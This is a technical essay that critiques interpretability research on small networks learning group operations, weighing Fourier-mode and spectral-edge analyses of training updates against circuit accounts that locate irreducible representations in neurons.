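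$$\frac{1}{48}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{48}\right) \approx 0.093$$

A share of 0.40 is 4.3 times this baseline, not 19 times, but it is still far above what noise would produce. The probability that noise gives some frequency a share of $x$ or more is at most $48(1-x)^{47}$, which is about two in a billion for 0.40 and about 1 per cent for 0.16. The peaks for $a^2+b^2$, between 0.10 and 0.15, are much less unusual, since noise reaches 0.12 about one time in nine. When Xu applied logarithms to addition, the shares also fell to roughly the level of noise.

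However, noise is too weak a baseline. A transformer that adds with a few key frequencies has them throughout its activations, so a shift in almost any direction might produce a pattern containing them. The bulk directions for addition suggest this, because frequency 26 was among the three strongest for all five directions that Xu lists, including the two from the bulk, one of which peaked at that frequency. The leading directions had an average share of 0.29 and the bulk directions 0.18, and this ratio of 1.6 is a better measure than 19 of what is special about the edge.

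Shifting the weights along random directions would give a cleaner comparison. Xu did this with 50 random directions in a test of sparse features, but did not report Fourier spectra for those directions.

Averaging over pairs also removes some of the variation in $f_k$, and the share in step 6 is a share of only what remains. If $f_k$ depended mostly on $a-b$ and only slightly on $a+b$, the averages could still have a sharp peak. A two-dimensional Fourier transform of the addition network's response, which needs no averaging, also showed power at frequency 26 in both inputs, so the grouping did not create this frequency. In a separate fit, waves in $a+b$ at all frequencies explained 17 to 29 per cent of the variance in the change to the hidden state.

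### A squared change can double a frequency

Step 4 squares the change in the hidden state before any Fourier transform, and this can alter the frequencies. Suppose one activation changes by $c + \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle of $a+b$ at frequency $k$. The squared change is

$$(c+\cos\theta)^2 = c^2 + \tfrac12 + 2c\cos\theta + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta$$

The last term is a wave at frequency $2k$. With $c=1$, 94 per cent of the power stays at $k$. With $c=0.1$, 86 per cent moves to $2k$, and with $c=0$ all of it does. If one activation changes by $\cos\theta$ and another by $\sin\theta$, their squares add up to 1 for every input, so $f_k$ is constant even though the hidden state changes at frequency $k$.

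Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, so a peak at 26 could come from frequency 13. A peak at 25 could come from frequency 36, because 2 × 36 = 72 = 97 − 25. Squaring the sum of two waves with different frequencies also produces waves at the sum and difference of those frequencies.

For addition, one result is evidence against this explanation. Xu also split the change in the hidden state itself into principal components. The first component for $v_1$ had 67 per cent of its power at frequency 26. A component is a weighted sum of the changes, with no squaring, so frequency 26 is actually present in the response to $v_1$.

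Subtraction may be simpler than it looks, however. Xu lists the frequencies 6, 10, 16, 32 and 41 across subtraction's leading directions. Since 10 is 16 − 6 and 32 is twice 16, squaring could produce four of these five from waves at 6 and 16 alone. This may be a coincidence, because so many sums and differences are possible, but a Fourier transform of the unsquared change would show whether it is.

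### Heads, activations and sparse features

Xu also looked for the edge with three standard tools and concluded that they cannot detect its structure. Xu first tested whether a leading direction is concentrated in one attention head. The score is the largest share of the direction's squared length in any block of weights, where a block is one matrix in one head, with four matrices per head, four heads per layer and two layers. The score was about 0.14, which Xu calls barely above the even share of 0.125.

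The 0.125 baseline is the even share for eight such blocks, but there are 32. An even share is then 0.031, so the largest block, at 0.14, would hold about 4.5 times that. Each block has 4,096 weights, so a random direction would rarely depart from an even spread by more than a few per cent. Perhaps Xu combined the four matrices of each head before taking the largest share, in which case 0.14 is close to even. The published formula and the published baseline can't both be right. On either reading, about 86 per cent of the direction lies outside the largest block, which rules out a single head. The test doesn't cover hidden neurons, because step 1 leaves out their weights.

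In the second test, Xu checked whether a shift changes the hidden state in only a few directions. The effective rank, a count of directions that gives less weight to the weaker ones, was about 40 out of a possible 128. It would also be 40 if one direction held three-eighths of the variance and the other 127 shared the rest evenly, so the change is spread out but could still have one dominant part. The sharp frequency in the first principal component for addition suggests that this part is the one to examine.

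For the third test, Xu trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state using a few features from a dictionary, here 32 out of 512. Xu then listed the 20 features that each leading direction changed most and compared the lists. For addition, two lists had an overlap of 0.25 (1 is complete agreement), or 8 shared features. For subtraction, the overlap was 0.60, or 15 shared features. Random directions produced average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83, depending on the task, and the overlap between leading directions did not exceed the random average for any task.

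That is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the overlap. But the test compares directions with one another and doesn't examine what the features respond to. If the autoencoder had learned a feature for frequency 26, and most shifts disturbed it, the overlap would be high for random directions and the test would miss the feature.

### Whether frequency 26 belongs to the trained algorithm

Xu argues that the same frequencies appear in the updates and in the finished network, and that training therefore selects the modes the network later uses. For the finished network, Xu cites Nanda and colleagues as finding frequency 25 in addition modulo 97. But they worked modulo 113, and 25 was not among their main network's key frequencies. Even if it had been, that would not be evidence about a network trained modulo 97.

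The relevant comparison is with the transformer that produced the updates, but Xu reports no Fourier transform of its trained weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives an example of such a check on networks that add modulo 31. It ranks the input frequencies by their power in the first layer's weights, then keeps or removes the strongest ones and compares the accuracy with that for randomly chosen frequencies. The claim would have direct support if removing frequency 26 from Xu's addition network destroyed its accuracy and removing other frequencies did not.

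It is also unclear whether the frequency is stable. Xu reports that $v_1$ peaks at frequency 25 at the moment of generalisation, at 32.8 times the uniform level, or about 68 per cent of the power. In the later spectra, $v_1$ peaks at 26 with 33 per cent. Either the leading direction changed from one irrep to another or the two analyses differ in some other way. All the published spectra come from networks with seed 42, so there are no results from other seeds to help settle the question.

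The same gap affects the claim that networks reuse modes across tasks. Xu trained a transformer on addition, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$ together, with separate output weights for each task. In the analysis for $a^2+b^2$, frequency 26 had a 0.20 share of the power, compared with 0.09 in a network trained on that task alone. Xu concludes that the computation for $a^2+b^2$ reused the mode used for addition.

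But the number 26 comes from a separate network trained only on addition, and Xu doesn't show that addition uses frequency 26 in the three-task network. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), a study of six addition networks modulo 113, found that the selected frequencies vary with the seed, and warns against treating equal frequency numbers in different networks as the same learned object. A shared seed might even produce a match without any reuse. Two transformers with the same seed may start with many of the same weights, and, as He and colleagues showed, random starting weights can decide which frequencies come to dominate.

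The order of learning also makes it harder to describe addition as a finished component that the squares task reused. The functional-mode paper reports that addition generalised at step 17,900, multiplication at 24,800 and squares at 30,500. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) lists the same three numbers for seed 42 but assigns them to multiplication, squares and addition respectively, and finds that order with the other two seeds as well. Squares therefore generalised before addition. Reuse is still possible, because a network can build most of a solution well before its accuracy on unseen pairs rises, as Nanda and colleagues found.

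### Removing the edge and moving along it

In a follow-up paper, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) studied two tasks outside modular arithmetic. In the first, a transformer reads a sequence of brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is. In the second, SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump left twice" into a sequence of actions. Each update is the sum of a part from the gradient and a part from weight decay, so Xu could measure how much each part contributes to movement along the leading direction. The windows contained only five updates.

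| | Brackets | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient's share before generalisation | 98% | 89% |
| Gradient's share at generalisation | 5% | 0.2% |
| Gradient's share late in training | 87% | 2% |
| Functional content of the edge ($R^2$) | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy lost when Xu removed the edge | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Xu describes two phases, in which the edge first carries learning and then, once the network generalises, compresses the weights. SCAN fits this well, and its edge ends up with almost no functional content. Brackets fit less well, because the gradient again supplies most of the movement late in training.

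The Fourier result for brackets is also less impressive than it appears. Xu grouped the network's response by nesting depth, from 0 to 12, and found 87 per cent of the power at the lowest frequency. But a straight-line trend over those 13 levels would put 62 per cent there, and the edge and the bulk both peaked at that frequency.

When Xu deleted the two leading directions from the attention weights of the bracket network, accuracy fell by 0.58 on average over three seeds. Deleting two random directions changed it by less than 0.0001. Yet shifting the weights along the leading direction hardly changed the output, with a maximum divergence of about 0.00005 between the output probabilities before and after. Xu's explanation is that the network depends on the orientation of the edge but not on its position along the edge.

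A simpler explanation is that deleting the leading directions changes the weights far more than deleting random ones. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so it moves the network along its weight vector. Where weight decay supplies nearly all the movement, the leading direction probably lies close to that vector, and deleting it would remove a large part of the attention weights. Two random directions out of 131,072 account for only about 0.0015 per cent of the weights' squared length. Xu says that size does not explain the damage because both interventions remove two dimensions, but they can still remove very different amounts of weight.

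Honarvar used more closely matched controls in a small task where a transformer must recall which symbol followed an earlier one. Suppressing the leading directions during training lowered accuracy on unseen sequences, but suppressing control directions matched for energy and weight matrices did not. A similar control for the bracket network would show how much of the 0.58 is due specifically to the edge.

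Xu puts modular arithmetic in a separate class, where the edge keeps its functional content after generalisation because the gradient continues to drive it. The follow-up calls the gradient share for those networks "high" but gives no measurement, and its experiments cover only the other two tasks. Xu predicts that the edges in large language models will be like the one in SCAN, reducing the size of the weights and carrying little information about what the model has learned.

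## What it means to say that an irreducible representation is localised

The main $S_5$ network of Chughtai and colleagues has seven neurons that carry only the sign irrep. In the addition network that Xu studied, the leading update directions involve every attention head. Both findings bear on whether irreps have a location, but they don't contradict each other, because the first describes a trained network and the second describes how weights changed during training. Even for a trained network, "localised" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

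### Four claims about location

| Claimed location of an irrep | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named component, such as a head | Removing the component removes this irrep from the logits and spares the others | The irrep survives, or others disappear with it | Weak: in one addition transformer, two of four heads each worked at a single frequency |
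| A set of neurons | Each neuron carries one irrep, and deleting the set removes only that irrep | Most neurons mix irreps | Strong on $S_5$; fairly strong in one addition transformer, where 433 of 512 neurons fit one frequency |
| A subspace of the weights or activations | Removing a few directions removes only this irrep | Removing them does no harm, or harms other irreps as much | Strong: in one addition transformer, ten directions in the hidden layer were enough, two per frequency |
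| Only the pattern over inputs | The pattern is clear, and equally informed searches of neurons and subspaces fail | Some neurons or directions carry the irrep | The pattern exists, but nobody has shown the "only" |

The evidence for localisation in components is weak because the two other heads in that transformer strengthened all five frequencies together. A network with one hidden layer can combine the two inputs only in that layer, so the multiplication must happen there by design.

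The subspace claim is easy to satisfy in a wide layer. Chughtai and colleagues embed each of the 120 permutations as 256 numbers. A random embedding of this size would almost certainly give the permutations 120 independent directions. Every irrep would then have its own directions, and one could delete the standard irrep without changing the sign irrep. Training reduced the number of directions in use to 17, but it wasn't needed to separate the irreps. Subspaces are more informative in later layers, where a few directions can be enough to produce the right answers.

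As for the last row, a network that carries an irrep in its neurons usually shows it in its responses over inputs too, because shifting those neurons' weights changes their activations in a related pattern. A clear pattern over inputs is therefore compatible with all four claims. To support "only", someone would have to search the neurons and subspaces with the same knowledge of the group and find nothing.

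### The case for functional modes

Xu's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading directions of recent weight updates carry what the network is learning.
2. These directions show no structure in attention heads, in the rank of the change in activations, or in sparse features.
3. They do show structure in how strongly the network responds to different inputs.
4. Functions over the inputs, and not parts of the network, are therefore the right objects to study.

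The updates cover only part of what a network learns, because Xu tracked the attention weights but not the hidden-layer matrices, which contain just as many weights. Zhong and colleagues analysed a network that learned modular addition without attention, so all the essential learning can happen in the kinds of weights that Xu didn't track. The leading updates also don't necessarily reflect learning, because weight decay caused almost all the late movement along the leading direction in SCAN.

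The leading directions, and so the functional modes, also depend on how the weights are written down, not only on the function the network computes. An attention head computes its attention scores by multiplying queries by keys, which come from separate query and key weights. Suppose we multiplied the query weights and any query biases by ten at every recorded step, and divided the key weights and any key biases by ten. Each recorded network would still compute the same function as before. But the query updates would be ten times as long and the key updates a tenth as long, so the singular value decomposition would generally pick out different directions.

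The absence of structure in heads is weaker evidence against localisation than it looks, because Xu measured where an update lies, not where an irrep lies. If every frequency in a network had its own neurons and its own head, one step of weight decay would still shrink all the weights by the same proportion. The update would therefore touch every head even though the mechanism was perfectly localised.

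Xu's comparison was also uneven, because the search for a pattern over inputs used coordinates chosen to suit the group, while the tests on heads, rank and sparse features used no knowledge of the group. The response for multiplication looked unstructured until Xu switched to discrete logarithms, and a search of the activations in unsuitable coordinates could fail for the same reason. For addition, a Fourier transform did reveal a dominant frequency in the first principal component of the change. This is structure in a direction of activation space, contrary to the second premise.

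The premise about inputs has the most support, but only for addition and multiplication. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the rest. Xu also measures how fast the loss on each input changes along a direction, which has the advantage of capturing effects on the output. Xu reports that each leading direction affects a coherent group of inputs, with little overlap between groups, while other directions have diffuse effects. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

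There is a mathematical difficulty as well. Xu defines a network's functional subspace as all weighted sums of the response functions $f_k$. But each $f_k$ is the squared length of a change $\Delta h_k$ in the hidden state, and for a small shift along two directions at once the response is

$$\|\Delta h_1 + \Delta h_2\|^2 = f_1 + f_2 + 2\,\Delta h_1\cdot\Delta h_2$$

The last term generally lies outside the subspace. If two leading directions have equal singular values, any other orthogonal pair in the same plane would be equally valid but could give a different functional subspace. Using the changes $\Delta h_k$ directly would avoid this ambiguity.

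Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to update directions, and the irreps in a finished network could still have a location. Xu partly accepts this, describing circuit analysis as an account of the destination of training and the spectral edge as an account of its trajectory. Xu makes no claim beyond modular arithmetic, and says the critical test is whether a language model's leading updates align with any interpretable pattern when nobody knows the right coordinates in advance.

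### The case for circuits

The argument for localisation is that neurons cluster by irrep, ablations are selective, and a proof based on the weights succeeds. The clustering is well supported. It is exact in the main $S_5$ network, and He and colleagues prove that training produces it in networks that square their inputs.

The ablations show which irreps the network depends on, but they are no evidence that particular neurons hold those irreps, which is the conclusion people usually draw. To remove an irrep from the activations, Chughtai and colleagues treated each neuron's activations on all input pairs as a list and subtracted the part that follows $\rho(ab)$. This deletes a pattern over inputs from the whole layer. If one mixed the neurons' activations in any reversible way and undid the mixture in the output weights, the same ablation would give exactly the same losses. A supporter of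 the functional reading could therefore cite the ablations too.

Deleting an irrep's neurons would directly test whether it is localised in them. Stander and colleagues deleted neurons, but they chose them by coset concentration and not by irrep. Deleting the seven sign neurons would probably remove the sign irrep's contribution to the logits and almost nothing else, because 99.9 per cent of the variance in those neurons' output weights lies in the sign irrep's subspace.

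The proofs by Wu and colleagues are tied more closely to location because they depend on a label for every neuron. But a high bound doesn't rule out a different explanation that would also yield a proof.

### Objections to locating irreps in neurons

The standard irrep occupies 119 of the 128 neurons in the main $S_5$ network, or 93 per cent of the layer, so the word "localised" hardly fits it. The word does suit the sign irrep, and also frequency 14 in Nanda and colleagues' network, which had 44 of 512 neurons. The clustering establishes that each neuron is dedicated to one irrep, but an irrep's share of the layer can be large or small.

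The number of neurons is partly arbitrary. In a network with one matrix on each side of the ReLU, if we replace a neuron with two copies and divide all the weights of each copy by $\sqrt2$, each copy contributes half as much to the logits as the original did, because the factor applies once before the ReLU and once after it. The sum of the squared weights stays the same, so weight decay doesn't favour either one neuron or two. This may be why Wu and colleagues often found several neurons for the same pair of vectors, with about the same combined strength for every pair.

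An irrep's location in the network also changes with the random seed. If only the order of the hidden neurons changes, the network still computes the same function. A change in which irreps appear may matter more, depending on the group. For addition modulo a prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use to compare neurons. Two addition networks with different frequencies may therefore have the same circuit under different labels.

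No such relabelling of $S_5$ turns the standard irrep into standard times sign, so a network that learns one has learned something different from a network that learns the other. The relabellings that preserve the group's multiplication table only rename the five objects, which changes neither a permutation's parity nor how many objects it leaves in place.

The rho-set account is the best available, but it fails for about half of the $S_5$ networks. Each neuron in those networks still represents a single irrep. The account fails to explain how the neurons work together, so researchers know where the irreps are in these networks without fully knowing how the networks use them.

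A more basic objection is that neurons are an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which is true in linear networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks that compute $W_2W_1x$, with no activation function. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. Even in the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the hidden activations can be rotated freely. Rotating two neurons that carry different irreps by 45 degrees would make each carry both, without changing the output or the total squared weights.

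A ReLU removes this freedom. Suppose two neurons receive the values 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair counterclockwise by 45 degrees first gives $\sqrt2$ and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The only reversible linear changes that commute with ReLU are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors.

Neurons matter only because the non-linearity acts on them one by one. This needn't weaken the circuit reading, because the ReLU is also the only step at which a one-hidden-layer network can combine $a$ and $b$ non-linearly, but it does limit the reading to that step. No such activation function acts on the coordinates of embeddings or of the hidden state that Xu measured, so a subspace is a more sensible unit there than a single coordinate.

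### Whether the function fixes the mechanism

The coset and matrix accounts of $S_5$ are a good test of whether knowing a network's function is enough to know its mechanism. In their ideal forms, they give logits that differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities. No experiment on inputs and outputs could therefore tell the two ideal networks apart. The evidence that separated the two accounts came from the weights, where Stander and colleagues found neurons that are nearly constant on cosets.

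The character formula leaves some of the variance in real networks' logits unexplained, and the rho-set account has its own exact formula for the logits. Testing whether that formula explains the remaining variance could provide evidence for one account over the other, even though the test would use only inputs and outputs.

Causal tests that change an intermediate value can also fail to distinguish the two accounts. Two algorithms passed such a test on the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues. If the intermediate value is $\rho(ab)$ for the standard irrep, both accounts can pass, because the answers to the 25 coset questions determine $\rho(ab)$ and vice versa. A useful test would have to target something that only one account contains, such as the 64 products of matrix entries or the 25 sums $l(a)+r(b)$.

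Braun and colleagues show that the linear networks they study can solve a task with almost any hidden activations. In one solution they constructed for a task about a hierarchy of items, the activations trace the shape of an elephant. Neither requiring low error on new data nor requiring robustness to noisy inputs ruled out such solutions. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights did rule them out, as did requiring the smallest total squared weights. Under either of these last two requirements, the training data determine how similar the hidden activations are for any two inputs.

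They found similar freedom in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered one network so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. In networks trained from eight random starts, they also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as duplicating neurons or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. After these changes, noise in the weights raised the error faster than in the original networks, although duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

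Most of the group networks were trained with weight decay, so a preference for small weights may help explain why their irreps are so visible. Morwani and colleagues' margin theorem supports this explanation for networks that square their inputs. But a preference for small weights doesn't fully explain which irreps networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks learned the standard irrep more often than standard times sign, even though standard times sign, they note, performs better for the same total weight. Its character separates the right answer from the closest wrong one by 3, compared with 2 for the standard irrep.

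Weight decay can also make internal structure harder to find. In the bracket task, Xu took a network that had already generalised, trained it further with four strengths of weight decay, and then tried to predict nesting depth from the activations with a linear formula.

| Weight decay | Accuracy | Variance in depth explained by a linear formula | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 99% | 40.4 |
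| 0.5 | 97.2% | 90% | 17.7 |
| 1 (as before) | 98.2% | 85% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 71% | 14.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the linear formula did much worse as weight decay increased. A small non-linear network could still recover 99 per cent of the variance in every case, so the information was present in a form that a linear search would partly miss. If a search for an irrep's subspace in a transformer fails, the irrep might likewise be present in a non-linear form.

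Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations fit a single network. Their small XOR network had 85 sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations that passed the causal test perfectly. As they widened the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

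These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. The XOR network has only 18 connections, so its 85 perfect sub-networks must overlap heavily, and some may differ only by an unimportant connection. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both passed the causal test. Using a larger network may not be enough to solve the problem, since the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

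Harder tasks may allow fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no significant change after that. An $S_5$ network has to give the right answer among 120 for each of 14,400 input pairs, which is far more demanding than XOR. This may be partly why researchers have only a few serious accounts of such networks, but nobody has counted the alternatives.

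### What each reading is good for

The two readings are compatible unless one holds that an irrep exists only as a pattern over inputs. A character formula for the logits describes what a network computes, and the neurons and their weights describe how it computes it. Functional modes add information about how training changes the network. Which description is more useful depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control even if it isn't unique.

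A well-fitting formula for the function is enough to predict the logits on ordinary inputs. Predicting what happens after someone alters the network, for example by reversing the sign of one input, requires knowing the weights. Functional modes might predict which inputs the next training steps will affect most. That would be a natural test of them, but Xu's paper doesn't report such a prediction.

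For now, the circuit reading is more useful for editing a network. Someone who wants to remove the sign irrep from the main $S_5$ network can delete seven known neurons. Moving the weights along a leading update direction does not offer comparable control, at least in the bracket network, where Xu found that it barely changed the output.

One can guarantee a network's behaviour without knowing its weights by trying every input, which is feasible for the 14,400 pairs of elements in $S_5$. When there are too many inputs to try, a guarantee has to be derived from the weights, and the only compact proofs for permutation networks rely on labels for individual neurons.

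A high similarity score between two group networks is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one linear network's hidden activations from another's, the score depended mainly on how constrained each network's weights were, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only where neurons peak, but their method leaves out the output weights, so two architectures could have the same distribution of peaks and still combine their neurons differently.
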